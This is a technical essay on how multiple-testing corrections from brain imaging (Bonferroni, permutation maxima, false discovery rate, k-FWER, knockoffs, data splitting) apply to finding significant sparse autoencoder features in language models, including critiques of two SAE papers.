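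## Multiple-testing corrections from brain imaging and which of them carry over

Once every feature has a score, a multiple-testing correction determines how high the score must be for a feature to count as a discovery. Early fMRI studies often had no such correction. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the usual standard was a p-value below 0.001 at each voxel, which lets through about 100 of 100,000 voxels by chance. The same rule would let through about 33 of 32,768 features. Bzdok (2016), in *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, describes how researchers turned to the Bonferroni correction, and later to false discovery rates and thresholds on the size of active areas. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 still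 reported no formal correction.

Most of these methods also work for SAE features, except for those that depend on where voxels lie in the brain.

### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, works no matter how the features are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. For 32,768 features, the threshold is p = 0.0000015, so a two-sided test requires a difference of about 4.8 standard errors, or 0.48s in the running example.

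This threshold misses many real differences. A feature with a true difference of 0.5s passes 58% of the time, and one with a true difference of 0.2s passes in about one study in 400. To detect the smaller difference with 80% power, a researcher would need about 1,600 prompts per condition, four times as many as for a single test at the 5% level. Holm's version of the correction loosens the threshold after each discovery, but 100 discoveries among 32,768 features would loosen it by only 0.3%.

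Bonferroni also needs p-values that are accurate far into the tail, and t-tests on rarely active features often don't provide them. For example, a dataset might have 300 prompts with the behaviour and 100 without, and a feature might fire equally strongly on 23 of the 400. If all 23 happen to show the behaviour, Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to have different variances, gives t = 5.0 and the feature passes the Bonferroni threshold. With no true difference, the probability of this is about 0.0011, 700 times the intended rate, so about one in 1,000 such features would pass by chance. Exact permutation p-values for each feature avoid this problem.

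### Random field theory and cluster size

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for brain images because neighbouring voxels have similar noise, especially after researchers blur the images. Random field theory accounts for this by treating the map of test statistics as a smooth surface. Researchers estimate the smoothness from the data and measure the brain's volume in resolution elements, which are blocks about as wide as the blur. They then use these to calculate how many peaks above a given height noise alone would produce. At high thresholds, this expected number is almost equal to the probability of at least one peak, so researchers choose the height at which it is 0.05.

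Cluster-size inference uses the same smoothness to detect weaker activity that extends over a larger area:

1. Keep every voxel that passes a lenient first threshold, such as p below 0.01 or 0.001.
2. Join neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters.
3. Report only clusters so large that noise would produce one anywhere in the brain in at most 5% of studies.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested these methods on scans of 396 healthy people at rest, analysed as though the people had been performing a task. In one set of analyses they compared two randomly chosen groups, so any significant difference was a false positive. About 5% of analyses should have contained one. Across nearly two million analyses with the three main software packages, thresholds for single voxels mostly kept the rate at or below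 5%. Cluster-size inference produced false positives in up to 60% of analyses when the first threshold was p = 0.01. An informal rule that accepted any cluster of 80 cubic millimetres at p below 0.001 produced false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools.

The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the test to three million analyses and reached the same conclusions. It attributed most of the problem to the formulas' assumption that correlation between voxels fades with distance along a Gaussian curve. In real scans the correlation persists over longer distances, so noise forms larger clusters than the formulas predict. Smoothness also varies across the brain. Hayasaka, Phan and colleagues had already pointed out in *Nonstationary cluster-size inference with random field and permutation methods* that this variation increases false positives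 in smooth regions and reduces sensitivity in rough ones.

### The replies to Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field*, argued that Eklund and colleagues' results supported random field theory. The theory's formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only for high first thresholds, so they expected it to fail at p = 0.01. When they repeated the two-group comparison with a first threshold of p = 0.001, the error rates were acceptable. They had also kept the voxels close to their original size of 3 millimetres, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled them to 2 millimetres. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, a commentary that shares the title of Eklund and colleagues' paper, found that the choice of voxel size strongly affects the results.

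Flandin and Friston also objected that everyone in a simulated study had the same imaginary task schedule, so any brain signal that happened to follow it would appear in the whole group and look like a real response. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) gave each person a different random schedule, and the error rates were no lower. They did find a shared artefact near a large vein, which explained why even permutation tests had sometimes failed when testing a single group's average response. Comparing two groups cancelled the artefact. Cleaning the scans and using two-sided tests brought the error rate of single-group permutation tests to about 5%, although one dataset also needed a cleaning program retrained on its own scans.

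The two sides therefore agreed that a first threshold of 0.01 was unsafe, but disagreed mainly about whether this discredited the theory. Fewer studies were affected than early headlines suggested. NISOX's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) corrected two sentences that had implied all 40,000 fMRI publications were affected. The 2018 paper estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the most problematic setting. Even for those studies, a 70% chance of at least one false positive does not mean that 70% of the positives are false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explains.

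### Why features have no clusters of this kind

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary. If we reordered the features along with their encoder and decoder weights, the SAE would produce the same reconstructions. Features 500 and 501 are therefore no more likely to have similar noise than features 500 and 20,000. Because the distance between two feature numbers has no meaning, there is no smoothness to estimate, and a run of consecutive features that all pass a lenient threshold is not evidence of a real effect.

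Researchers could instead define neighbours by, for example, how similar the features' directions are or how often they fire together. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* does something similar in brain imaging, using connections between nerve fibres to decide which measurements should support each other. It has no formula for the results expected by chance, so it estimates them by repeating the whole procedure on shuffled data. The same approach should work for groups of similar SAE features, but a significant cluster would show only that at least one feature in the group differs, not which ones.

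### Permuting the labels and keeping the maximum

Permutation tests also take correlation into account, and they need no spatial layout. Nichols and Holmes explained the method to brain-imaging researchers in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002). For SAE features, it works as follows:

1. Compute a statistic for every feature, such as the difference between conditions divided by its standard error.
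2. Shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the 400 prompts. Each prompt keeps all of its 32,768 feature values.
3. Recompute every statistic and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 maxima, including the one from the true labels.
5. For each feature, calculate the share of maxima that are at least as large as its original statistic. This is its corrected p-value.

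A feature passes at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds the 501st largest maximum, following the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*. Recording the maximum works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when the largest chance result passes the threshold. The tests need not be independent if the distribution of the maximum comes from permutations (Brainder, *Why the maximum statistic?*, 2017).

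Shuffling preserves correlations between features because the feature values for each prompt stay together. If the 32,768 features consisted of 3,277 groups of about ten identical features, the threshold would drop from 4.8 standard errors to 4.3. It would drop by the same amount if only one feature in ten were ever active, because an inactive feature can never supply the maximum. The researcher doesn't have to know or estimate the number of groups or active features.

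Computing time used to be the main obstacle to permutation tests. Eklund, Andersson and Knutsson reported in *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods* (2011) that the tests could take hours or days for one person's scans, and used graphics processors to speed them up. Ten thousand shuffles of the running example require about 130 billion multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in seconds.

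### How a few features can set the threshold for all

The maximum works poorly as a common threshold if some features have much larger chance differences than others. Suppose a researcher uses raw differences and most features have s = 1, which alone would give a threshold of about 0.48. One more feature has an activation of 200 on a single prompt and zero on the rest. Wherever the shuffle places that prompt, the feature's difference is 200/200 = 1 in one direction or the other. Every maximum is therefore at least 1, and any feature with an observed difference below 1 gets a corrected p-value of 100%, even though a difference of 1 is ten standard errors for most features.

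Owen, Sekihara and Nagarajan (2012), in *Non-Parametric Statistical Thresholding for Sparse Magnetoencephalography Source Reconstructions*, found this problem in data that resemble SAE activations. They estimated brain activity from magnetic fields outside the head, using algorithms that assign almost no activity to most voxels and high activity to a few. In their simulations, the threshold taken from the maximum was too strict. They proposed pooling the top 1% or 5% of values from each resampled dataset and taking the threshold from the pool. This usually located the simulated sources more accurately, but it no longer controls the familywise error rate. With 32,768 features, pooling the top 1% and setting the threshold at the 5% level would allow about 16 false positives per study. The k-FWER method makes the permitted number explicit.

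Standardizing is a better remedy for SAE features. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, recommend a pivotal statistic, whose chance distribution does not depend on unknown quantities such as a feature's variance. Dividing each difference by its standard error gives an approximately pivotal statistic. The feature with one huge activation then has a statistic of 1 or −1 in every shuffle and no longer affects the threshold. The researcher must recompute the standard error after each shuffle because the values in each group change.

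Even standardized statistics have different tails across features when features fire rarely and the conditions are unequal in size. Among 1,000 independent features like the one that fired on 23 of 400 prompts, at least one would reach t = 5.0 in about two thirds of shuffles. The permutation test remains valid, unlike Bonferroni with Welch p-values, but such features raise its threshold above 5.0 for every feature. Using equal numbers of prompts, or excluding features with too few active prompts, lowers the threshold.

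Converting every statistic to a feature-specific p-value and recording the smallest would make features more comparable, but Winkler and colleagues warn that it can lose considerable power. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 0.0001. If 32,768 independent features are tested, at least one reaches this minimum in about 96% of shuffles, so no feature can have a corrected p-value below 0.96. The researcher would need at least 655,000 shuffles to reach 0.05.

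Step-down versions of the test help when a feature with a real difference raises the threshold for the others. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on every prompt with the behaviour and 0 on every other prompt. Shuffling mixes these values, which gives the feature's raw difference a standard deviation of 0.5 and roughly doubles the threshold for the other features, from 0.48 to about 0.98. A step-down test counts this feature as a discovery, removes it, recomputes the maxima from the remaining features, and repeats until nothing new passes. It would not remove the feature with one activation of 200, because that feature never passes. With standardized statistics, stepping down usually helps little, because removing even 300 of 32,768 features barely changes the maximum.

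### Shuffling whole prompts and templates

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that if there were no true difference, rearranging the labels would not change the joint distribution of the data. Individual tokens violate this assumption, so the researcher shuffles labels across whole prompts.

Templates further restrict how labels can be shuffled. If each template appears in both conditions, the researcher can shuffle labels within each template. If each appears in only one condition, all of a template's prompts must change condition together, and Winkler and colleagues require these blocks to be equal in size. Ten templates per condition allow 184,756 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value for a single feature is about 0.00001, which is too large for any feature to pass Bonferroni. The maximum-statistic test can still detect a feature, because it compares the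 feature with the distribution of the maximum and needs a corrected p-value of only 0.05. But its power will be low with only 20 independent units.

When two versions of a model read the same prompts, as in the study by Vetter and colleagues, a shuffle swaps the two versions' values for randomly chosen prompts, which flips the sign of the difference on those prompts. This method assumes that chance differences are symmetric around zero. A feature that occasionally fires very strongly in only one version may violate that assumption.

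### Controlling the false discovery rate

Single-voxel thresholds that control the familywise error rate have low power, so brain-imaging researchers often control the false discovery rate instead. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols brought this approach to the field in 2002. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 10%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
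3. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is no greater than q × i/m.
4. Declare the features in positions 1 to i discoveries, including any whose own p-value was above the limit for its position.

If 300 of 32,768 features pass with q = 10%, their p-values must be below 0.10 × 300/32,768, or about 0.0009. At this threshold, we would expect at most 30 features (10% of 300) to pass by chance. The threshold depends on the data, as the table shows for two-sided tests in the running example.

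| Discoveries | Largest p-value allowed | Smallest difference that passes | Expected to pass by chance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.47s | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.42s | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.36s | 10 |
| 300 | 0.0009 | 0.33s | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.30s | 100 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is most useful when many features differ. If 1,000 features had a true difference of 0.4s, it would find about 845 of them, along with about 90 false positives. Bonferroni would find about 210 and probably no false positives. But in the earlier example of 300 features with a true difference of 0.2s, Benjamini–Hochberg would typically find only one or two, because there would be too few small p-values to loosen the threshold.

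The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, conditions that SAE features do not always meet. If an SAE allows a fixed number of active features per token, one feature can displace another, which may make their activations negatively correlated. A variant that is valid under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 features. With 300 discoveries, this raises the smallest passing difference from 0.33s to 0.39s. The unmodified procedure usually comes close to its target even when tests are correlated, so the variant is often stricter than necessary.

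Correlation also matters because the false discovery rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study. Suppose 1,000 features share exactly the same noise and have no true difference. At a threshold of p = 0.0009, none would pass in most studies, but all 1,000 would pass in about one study in 1,100. The average can therefore be low even when a particular list consists mostly of false positives.

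Filtering the list afterwards can also raise its proportion of false positives. Suppose 30 of 300 discoveries are false and the researcher keeps only the 40 features whose explanations mention flattery. In the worst case, all 30 false positives are among those 40 and make up three quarters of the shorter list. This could happen if the real differences mostly concern prompt length or formatting. Filtering does not weaken familywise error control, because a list without false positives still has none after features are removed.

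### What belongs in the count of tests

All of these methods control errors within a family of tests. The family should include every comparison that could have supplied the reported result, even if the researcher mentions only one. Searching the SAEs of 32 layers, each with 32,768 features, requires about a million tests. If the researcher also tries three scores and five sets of prompts and reports the most convincing combination, the family contains 15.7 million tests.

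With Bonferroni, the required difference rises from 4.8 standard errors for one layer to 5.5 for 32 layers and 5.9 for the full search. Using about 50% more prompts would compensate for the whole rise from 4.8 to 5.9. Failing to count every attempt can be a much bigger problem than needing more prompts. If researchers try five independent sets of prompts and correct each separately at 5%, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Alternative dictionaries should also be counted for this reason, whether they differ in size or only in random seed.

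Scores computed on the same prompts usually agree closely, so counting each as a separate test is too strict. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, use synchronized permutations for similar cases, such as several kinds of scan or several hypotheses. For SAEs, the researcher would apply the same shuffle of prompt labels to every layer, dictionary and score, and record the maximum over all of them. The scores must first be on a comparable scale, or the one with the largest numbers will determine the threshold.

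When counting tests for the correction, a researcher can leave out features removed by a rule that ignores the labels, such as a minimum firing count in both conditions combined. Tests on new prompts form a new family, so if the researcher selects 20 features on the first prompts and tests only those on the new ones, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by 20.

When researchers control the false discovery rate, adding tests to the family can loosen the threshold. Suppose a researcher pools 65,536 tests from two layers and makes 2,000 discoveries at q = 10%, nearly all of them real differences in the first layer. The threshold is then p = 0.003. If no feature in the second layer truly differs, about 100 of its features will still pass. The pooled list is within the 10% target, but every discovery in the second layer is false. Researchers who want to make claims about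 individual layers should therefore control the rate within each layer and also account for having searched several.

### The surviving differences are still too large

A correction is a threshold, so the features that pass it have inflated measured differences, and a stricter correction inflates them more. In the running example, a feature with a true difference of 0.3s has an average measured difference of 0.52s if it passes Bonferroni and 0.40s if it passes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for 300 discoveries.

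## Applying error-rate control to sparse autoencoder features

Two papers apply error-rate control to real SAE features. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, tests whether each feature appears more often in one group of texts than in another, and tolerates a small fixed number of false positives. Enkhbayar tests whether each feature helps to predict a label once the other features are known, and aims for a false discovery rate of 10%. The two tests have different null hypotheses, so a feature can be a discovery under one but not the other.

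### Survey answers as lists of present features

Carlson developed the method for economists whose experiments include open-ended questions. The experimenters assign participants to two groups at random, ask each for a written answer, and want to know how the answers differ without deciding beforehand what to look for. The analysis has five steps:

1. Run every answer through a language model and an SAE.
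2. Record 1 for a feature if it fires on any token of the answer and 0 if it does not. Drop features that never fire.
3. For each remaining feature, take the difference between the groups in the share of answers that contain it, and divide by the standard error.
4. Find a common threshold by resampling, and keep the features that pass it.
5. Have a language model describe each of these features from the ten answers on which it is most active.

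Each participant writes one answer, so the observations are independent. Random assignment also ensures that the groups differ systematically only because of the treatment, which is not true of most contrasts between prompts. However, the SAE is used here only to measure text that the participants wrote, so the discoveries are not about the language model's own behaviour.

Carlson checks the descriptions on held-out answers. A second language model predicts from the description alone which answers contain the feature, and Carlson considers a feature well interpreted if more than 75% of the predictions are correct. This is a weak requirement for rare features, because if a feature appears in 10% of answers, always predicting that it is absent is correct 90% of the time.

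### Tolerating a few false positives

The k-FWER is the probability of k or more false positives. With k = 1, it is the ordinary familywise error rate. Carlson mostly uses k = 5 and holds the probability at 5%, so up to four false positives are acceptable.

The threshold therefore comes from the distribution of the fifth-largest chance result instead of the largest. For 32,768 independent features in the running example, this lowers the threshold from 4.8 standard errors to 4.0, or from 0.48s to 0.40s. A feature with a true difference of 0.4s then passes about 50% of the time instead of 21%. However, if no feature truly differs, the lower threshold produces an average of about two false positives per study.

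Carlson uses a multiplier bootstrap to estimate this distribution for correlated features. For each text, it draws one random number from a standard normal distribution and multiplies all of the text's deviations from the feature averages by that number. It then adds up the results for each feature. Because every feature in a text receives the same multiplier, the simulated noise has the same correlations as the real data. The bootstrap records the fifth-largest absolute value across features, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the 95th percentile of the recorded values. A permutation test could do much the same by recording the fifth-largest statistic in every shuffle.

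A step-down procedure by Romano and Wolf can then add discoveries. If at least k features pass the first threshold, the researcher removes them and computes a new threshold from the rest. But up to k − 1 of the removed features may be false positives, so the researcher has to compute a threshold with each possible set of k − 1 removed features put back, and use the highest. With 162 discoveries and k = 5, there are 27.6 million such sets. A faster version puts back only the k − 1 features that passed most narrowly, but Carlson's proof for it assumes that all the real differences are large enough to separate clearly from the noise.

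False discovery exceedance (FDX) is the probability that the proportion of false discoveries on a list is greater than a chosen limit. Because it uses a proportion, four false positives count for more on a short list than on a long one. Controlling the false discovery rate limits only the average proportion. Keeping the probability of exceeding 10% at or below 5% also guarantees a false discovery rate of at most 14.5%.

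Carlson obtains FDX control by extending a k-FWER list. If the list has R features, then with 95% confidence at most k − 1 are false. Adding the next q features in the ranking could add at most q more errors, so the proportion of false discoveries is at most

(k − 1 + q) / (R + q)

With 162 discoveries, k = 5 and a limit of 10%, the researcher can add 13 features. With 15 discoveries, the four permitted errors would be 27% of the list, so the procedure returns no features. A researcher who expects few discoveries should therefore choose a smaller k before seeing the results. Carlson also suggests fixing a short series of k values in advance, such as 1, 5 and 10, and reporting the smallest k at which each feature passes.

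### Why there can be more features than texts

A regression with more coefficients than observations has no unique solution, but this problem does not arise when each feature is tested separately. All the texts contribute to every feature's estimate. Extra features only push the largest chance values further into the tail, where the normal approximation has to remain accurate. With n texts and m features, Carlson's theory requires that

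B² × (ln(mn))⁵ / n

approach zero as the study grows. B measures how extreme a feature's values can be. Since m enters only through its logarithm, going from 5,420 to 54,200 features in a study of 758 texts roughly doubles this expression, and doubling the number of texts roughly compensates.

The theory describes a limit that real studies are far from reaching. With 758 texts, 5,420 features and B = 1, the expression is about 1,080. For larger k, the corresponding condition also contains a factor of k⁸, which is 390,625 for k = 5. The theorem alone therefore gives little assurance about a study of this size, although these values are not error estimates.

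Rare features are the hardest case. The theory requires every feature's variance to exceed a fixed positive value, but an indicator with firing rate r has variance r(1 − r), which is close to zero when r is small. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the variance to 1 but gives the rare active texts extreme values of about 1/√r. The average fourth power is then about 1/r, so the theory's limit on it requires B² to be at least of order 1/r. Substituting 1/r for B² changes the n in the denominator to rn, the expected number of active texts. A large study therefore helps with a rare feature only if it contains many texts on which that feature fires.

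Carlson tested the method with simulations based on one of the experiments, assigning the treatment at random so that every discovery was false. Each setting used 2,000 simulated datasets. The error rate exceeded 5% only with 150 texts and k = 1, and was otherwise too low. Carlson suggests the rates were probably low because the bootstrap treats every feature's noise as normal, whereas the t-statistics of very rare features have lighter tails. With equal groups, a feature active on c texts can reach a t-statistic of only about √c, even if all those texts are in one group, so a feature active on nine texts cannot pass a threshold of 4. Such rare features still raise the threshold for the others. When Carlson kept only features present in 1% to 99% of answers, the error rate came closer to 5% in the larger samples.

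The simulations do not cover every design. With groups of unequal size, rare features can produce very large t-statistics, as in the earlier example with 300 and 100 prompts. Carlson recommends that researchers assign placebo labels in their own data and raise k until there are too many false positives for that k. In one experiment, this happened only when k exceeded 1,700, far beyond what the theory covers.

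### Three economics studies re-analysed

Carlson applied the method to three published studies, one of which contributed two experiments.

| What participants wrote, and what differed | Answers | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of inflation, after reading an expert explanation or none | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Causes of inflation, after reading news about inflation or about tourism | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
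| Why someone joined a political campaign, with or without a sign that the person had read an article first | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| A work email, with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, the Bonferroni correction would have given 97 discoveries. Allowing for correlation raised this to 106, and tolerating four false positives raised it to 162, so most of the gain came from the more lenient error rate. The results also matched the original study by Andre and colleagues. Participants had read that pent-up demand caused inflation, and a day later their answers contained more features related to demand and spending.

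Andre and colleagues had also coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9 percentage points. Carlson found decreases in several features related to the war in Ukraine and to international actors, but none in features specific to energy. Carlson suggests that participants had shifted their attention from global causes to domestic ones. Finding no decrease in energy features is weak evidence for this, because the test could miss a drop as large as the one found by hand. If an energy feature appeared in about 15% of answers, a drop of 7.9 points would be about three standard errors, below the threshold of about 3.6 for 5,420 independent features with k = 5.

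In the campaign experiment, all five discoveries at k = 1 concerned articles or cited sources. The larger list added a feature for academic credentials, which became nearly 10 percentage points more common when the person had read an article. The original researchers had run a separate experiment on the role of the source's credibility. Carlson's first draft analysed the same campaign experiment using a different SAE, with 1,033 answers and 12,005 features. It reported two discoveries at k = 1 and 11 at k = 5, again mostly about articles, which suggests that the main result does not depend on one particular SAE.

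The email experiment had only 138 texts, and error-rate control failed in the simulations with 150 texts when k = 1. The experiment's 46 discoveries at k = 1 are therefore less reliable than the nominal 5% error rate suggests, although this failure did not occur in the simulations for k = 5. Three of the features responded to the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well", so the number of discoveries overstates the number of distinct differences.

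An appendix analyses 428 answers about inflation without a comparison group. Carlson tests the null hypothesis that a feature never appears in the population, and rejects it for 186 of 1,173 features. But all 1,173 had fired at least once, which already disproves that hypothesis. The 186 are the features that appeared often enough to pass the threshold, and the useful results are the estimated frequencies and their confidence intervals.

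### Knockoff copies as negative controls

Enkhbayar looked for features that indicate whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 features, kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, and selected among these with Model-X knockoffs. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this version of the knockoff method.

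A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that acts as a negative control. Knockoffs must be generated without looking at the labels, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. Each knockoff then has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but cannot add any information about the label.

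Enkhbayar fitted one logistic regression to the 512 features and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. Each feature's score is

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its copy|

If a feature adds no information, it is interchangeable with its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative features have W at or above t. The knockoff+ rule selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

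(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. This imbalance is good evidence that many of the features carry information about sentiment, provided that the copies are adequate. Because of the added 1 in the numerator, the rule selects either no features or at least ten at this target, so a researcher studying a behaviour with five relevant features would usually get an empty list.

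### Normal copies of features that are mostly zero

Enkhbayar writes that the method makes no assumptions about normality. The knockoff procedure itself does not, but it requires knowing the features' distribution, and Enkhbayar generated the knockoff copies as if that distribution were normal. The paper's abstract acknowledges this. One of the highest-scoring features fired on only 5.2% of sentences. Its copy has the right mean and correlations, but is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, which an SAE activation never is. These differences mean the feature and its copy are not exchangeable, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

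How much this raises the false discovery rate depends on the data. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, showed that the increase is proportional to the error in estimating each feature's distribution given the other features. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply in a debate about knockoffs for genetic data, describes them as usually quite robust but notes that poor copies can cause too many false positives. In an example from *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), the data came from a mixture of three normal distributions. Copies based on a single normal distribution led to a false discovery rate of 56%, compared with 18% for copies based on a mixture. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, notes that copies from an estimated distribution need separate justification.

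*Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) generates better copies from a model with extra zeros, which links the variables through a normal correlation structure. The model is designed for count data, such as counts of gut bacteria, so SAE features would need a similar model in which the values above zero are continuous. Candès and colleagues note that knockoffs are particularly suitable when unlabelled data are plentiful, because estimating the distribution of the features does not require labels. Unlabelled film reviews are easy to collect, so a researcher could fit such a model on far more than 4,096 sentences.

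More sentences would also make it possible to test more features. Enkhbayar reduced the dictionary to 512 features because estimating the correlations reliably required more sentences than features. This reduction ignored the labels and so did not favour false positives, but it discarded 32,256 features (98.4% of the dictionary), including most rare ones. It also changed the question to whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so a selected feature may be a proxy for a discarded one.

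### Selected does not mean real, and unselected does not mean noise

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features encode sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the other 75% does not follow, because missing a threshold is not evidence that a feature is uninformative. The scores suggest that more than 129 features carry information. Of the scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Uninformative features should split evenly between these two groups, so at most about 360 features are uninformative and at least about 150 are informative.

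The way the copies were constructed may also have limited the study's power. The covariance between each feature and its copy equals the feature's variance minus a constant s, which is the same for all features. Such copies can exist only if s is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, and this eigenvalue is close to zero if any two features are nearly identical. A single such pair would therefore make every copy almost the same as its original. It would then be hard for the regression to tell them apart, even for strongly informative features.

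Chance produces negative scores for uninformative features, and the method uses these scores to estimate its errors. Enkhbayar describes features with strongly negative scores (the lowest was −0.445) as misleading because their copies were more useful for predicting sentiment. With a new set of random copies, other features would probably have the lowest scores. Enkhbayar ran the analysis with a single random seed, so the paper does not show how many of the 129 selected features would pass again.

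Enkhbayar compares the scores of the selected features with those of the others and reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 as a sign of clear separation. This comparison is circular because the features were selected by those scores. Splitting normally distributed noise into the top quarter of values and the rest gives a d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

The other result is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, which Enkhbayar measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. In one place the paper attributes this figure to a classifier that used only the selected features, and in another to the one that used all 512 features and their copies. The difference matters because, without a penalty, a linear classifier with 1,024 columns would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 sentences with random labels, compared with about 57% for one with 129 columns. The penalty reduces this overfitting,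 but measuring by how much would require held-out sentences.

### No difference alone, or no added information

Carlson's marginal null hypothesis is that a feature is equally common in both groups, regardless of the other features. Enkhbayar's conditional null hypothesis is that a feature gives no further information about the label once the other features are known. The table shows what ideal tests of each hypothesis would find in a contrast between flattering and neutral answers if the dictionary's flattery feature captured the behaviour perfectly.

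| Feature | Marginal test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature for flattery | Discovery | Discovery |
| Exclamation marks, which are more common in flattering answers | Discovery | No discovery |
| Each of two identical features for flattery | Discovery | No discovery |
| Answer length, when the only flattery feature also responds to length | No discovery | Discovery |

In the last row, average length is the same in both conditions. Knowing the length still helps separate its effect on the flattery feature's activation from the effect of flattery.

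A marginal test suits features ranked by activation difference because it tests that same difference. Candès and colleagues object to using marginal tests to select variables because the p-values are generally invalid for the conditional hypothesis. They also note that marginal tests can have less power than conditional tests even when the variables are independent. The first objection applies if a researcher claims that a feature found by a marginal test carries information that the other features don't, but not if the claim is only that the feature's activation differs between two conditions.

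A conditional test is more useful for choosing among correlated features, such as those for flattery and exclamation marks. It separates them less cleanly in practice than in the table, because a real flattery feature will miss some flattering answers. Exclamation marks then still add a little information about which answers are flattering, and a large enough study will detect it.

Conditional tests are a poor choice when an SAE has split one concept into several similar features. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, only 2% of the variation in one is independent of the other. Measuring its separate contribution with the same precision as for an uncorrelated feature takes about 50 times as many prompts. The test may therefore miss both features, even though together they identify the behaviour well. A marginal test will usually find both, but it counts the same difference twice. Testing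 the pair as a group avoids both problems. For future work, Enkhbayar suggests a similar method that selects groups first and then individual features within them.

Neither hypothesis is about the effect of changing a feature. Guo and colleagues selected 39 features for a task about the languages spoken in different countries, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and an importance score that accounts for correlations between features. In one prompt about Turkey, the model Gemma-2-9B gave the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The first ablation altered the model's activations four times as much as the second. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often such reversals occur.

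## Estimating the size of a difference after selection

To account for selection when estimating a difference, a researcher can remeasure the selected features on data not used to choose them, or reuse the original data and correct for the selection. Remeasuring requires fewer assumptions. Correcting lets the researcher use all the data to find features, but it depends on a model of the noise and sometimes of the true differences.

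### Selecting on one half and measuring on the other

In the running example, data splitting has three steps:

1. Randomly assign 100 of the 200 prompts in each condition to a selection half and the rest to a measurement half, keeping prompts from the same template together.
2. Rank the 32,768 features on the selection half and choose 20.
3. Calculate the differences for those 20 features on the measurement half, and report all of them.

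The estimates are unbiased because noise in the measurement half had no influence on which features were chosen. They are also less precise. With 100 prompts per condition, the standard error is √(s²/100 + s²/100), or 0.14s instead of 0.10s, so a 95% confidence interval extends 0.28s either side of the estimate instead of 0.20s. However, the Bonferroni correction covers only 20 tests, so the threshold is p = 0.0025. Passing it requires a difference of 0.43s, compared with 0.48s when testing every feature on all the data.

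Despite the lower threshold, splitting the data usually reduces power, because a feature has to be selected in one half and then pass the test in the other. If few other features differ, one with a true difference of 0.5s has a 54% chance of reaching the top 20 and then a 70% chance of passing the test, so its overall power is 38%, compared with 58% for Bonferroni on the full data. Benjamini and Meir found a larger loss in simulated brain data. With 32 participants and a true correlation of 0.5, selecting on half the participants detected 25% of the active voxels, compared with about 75% when selecting on all of them.

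Rare features may have too few active prompts left in the measurement half. To pass a two-sided permutation test at p = 0.0025, a feature must be active on at least ten of the 200 prompts in that half, even if all the prompts it is active on show the behaviour.

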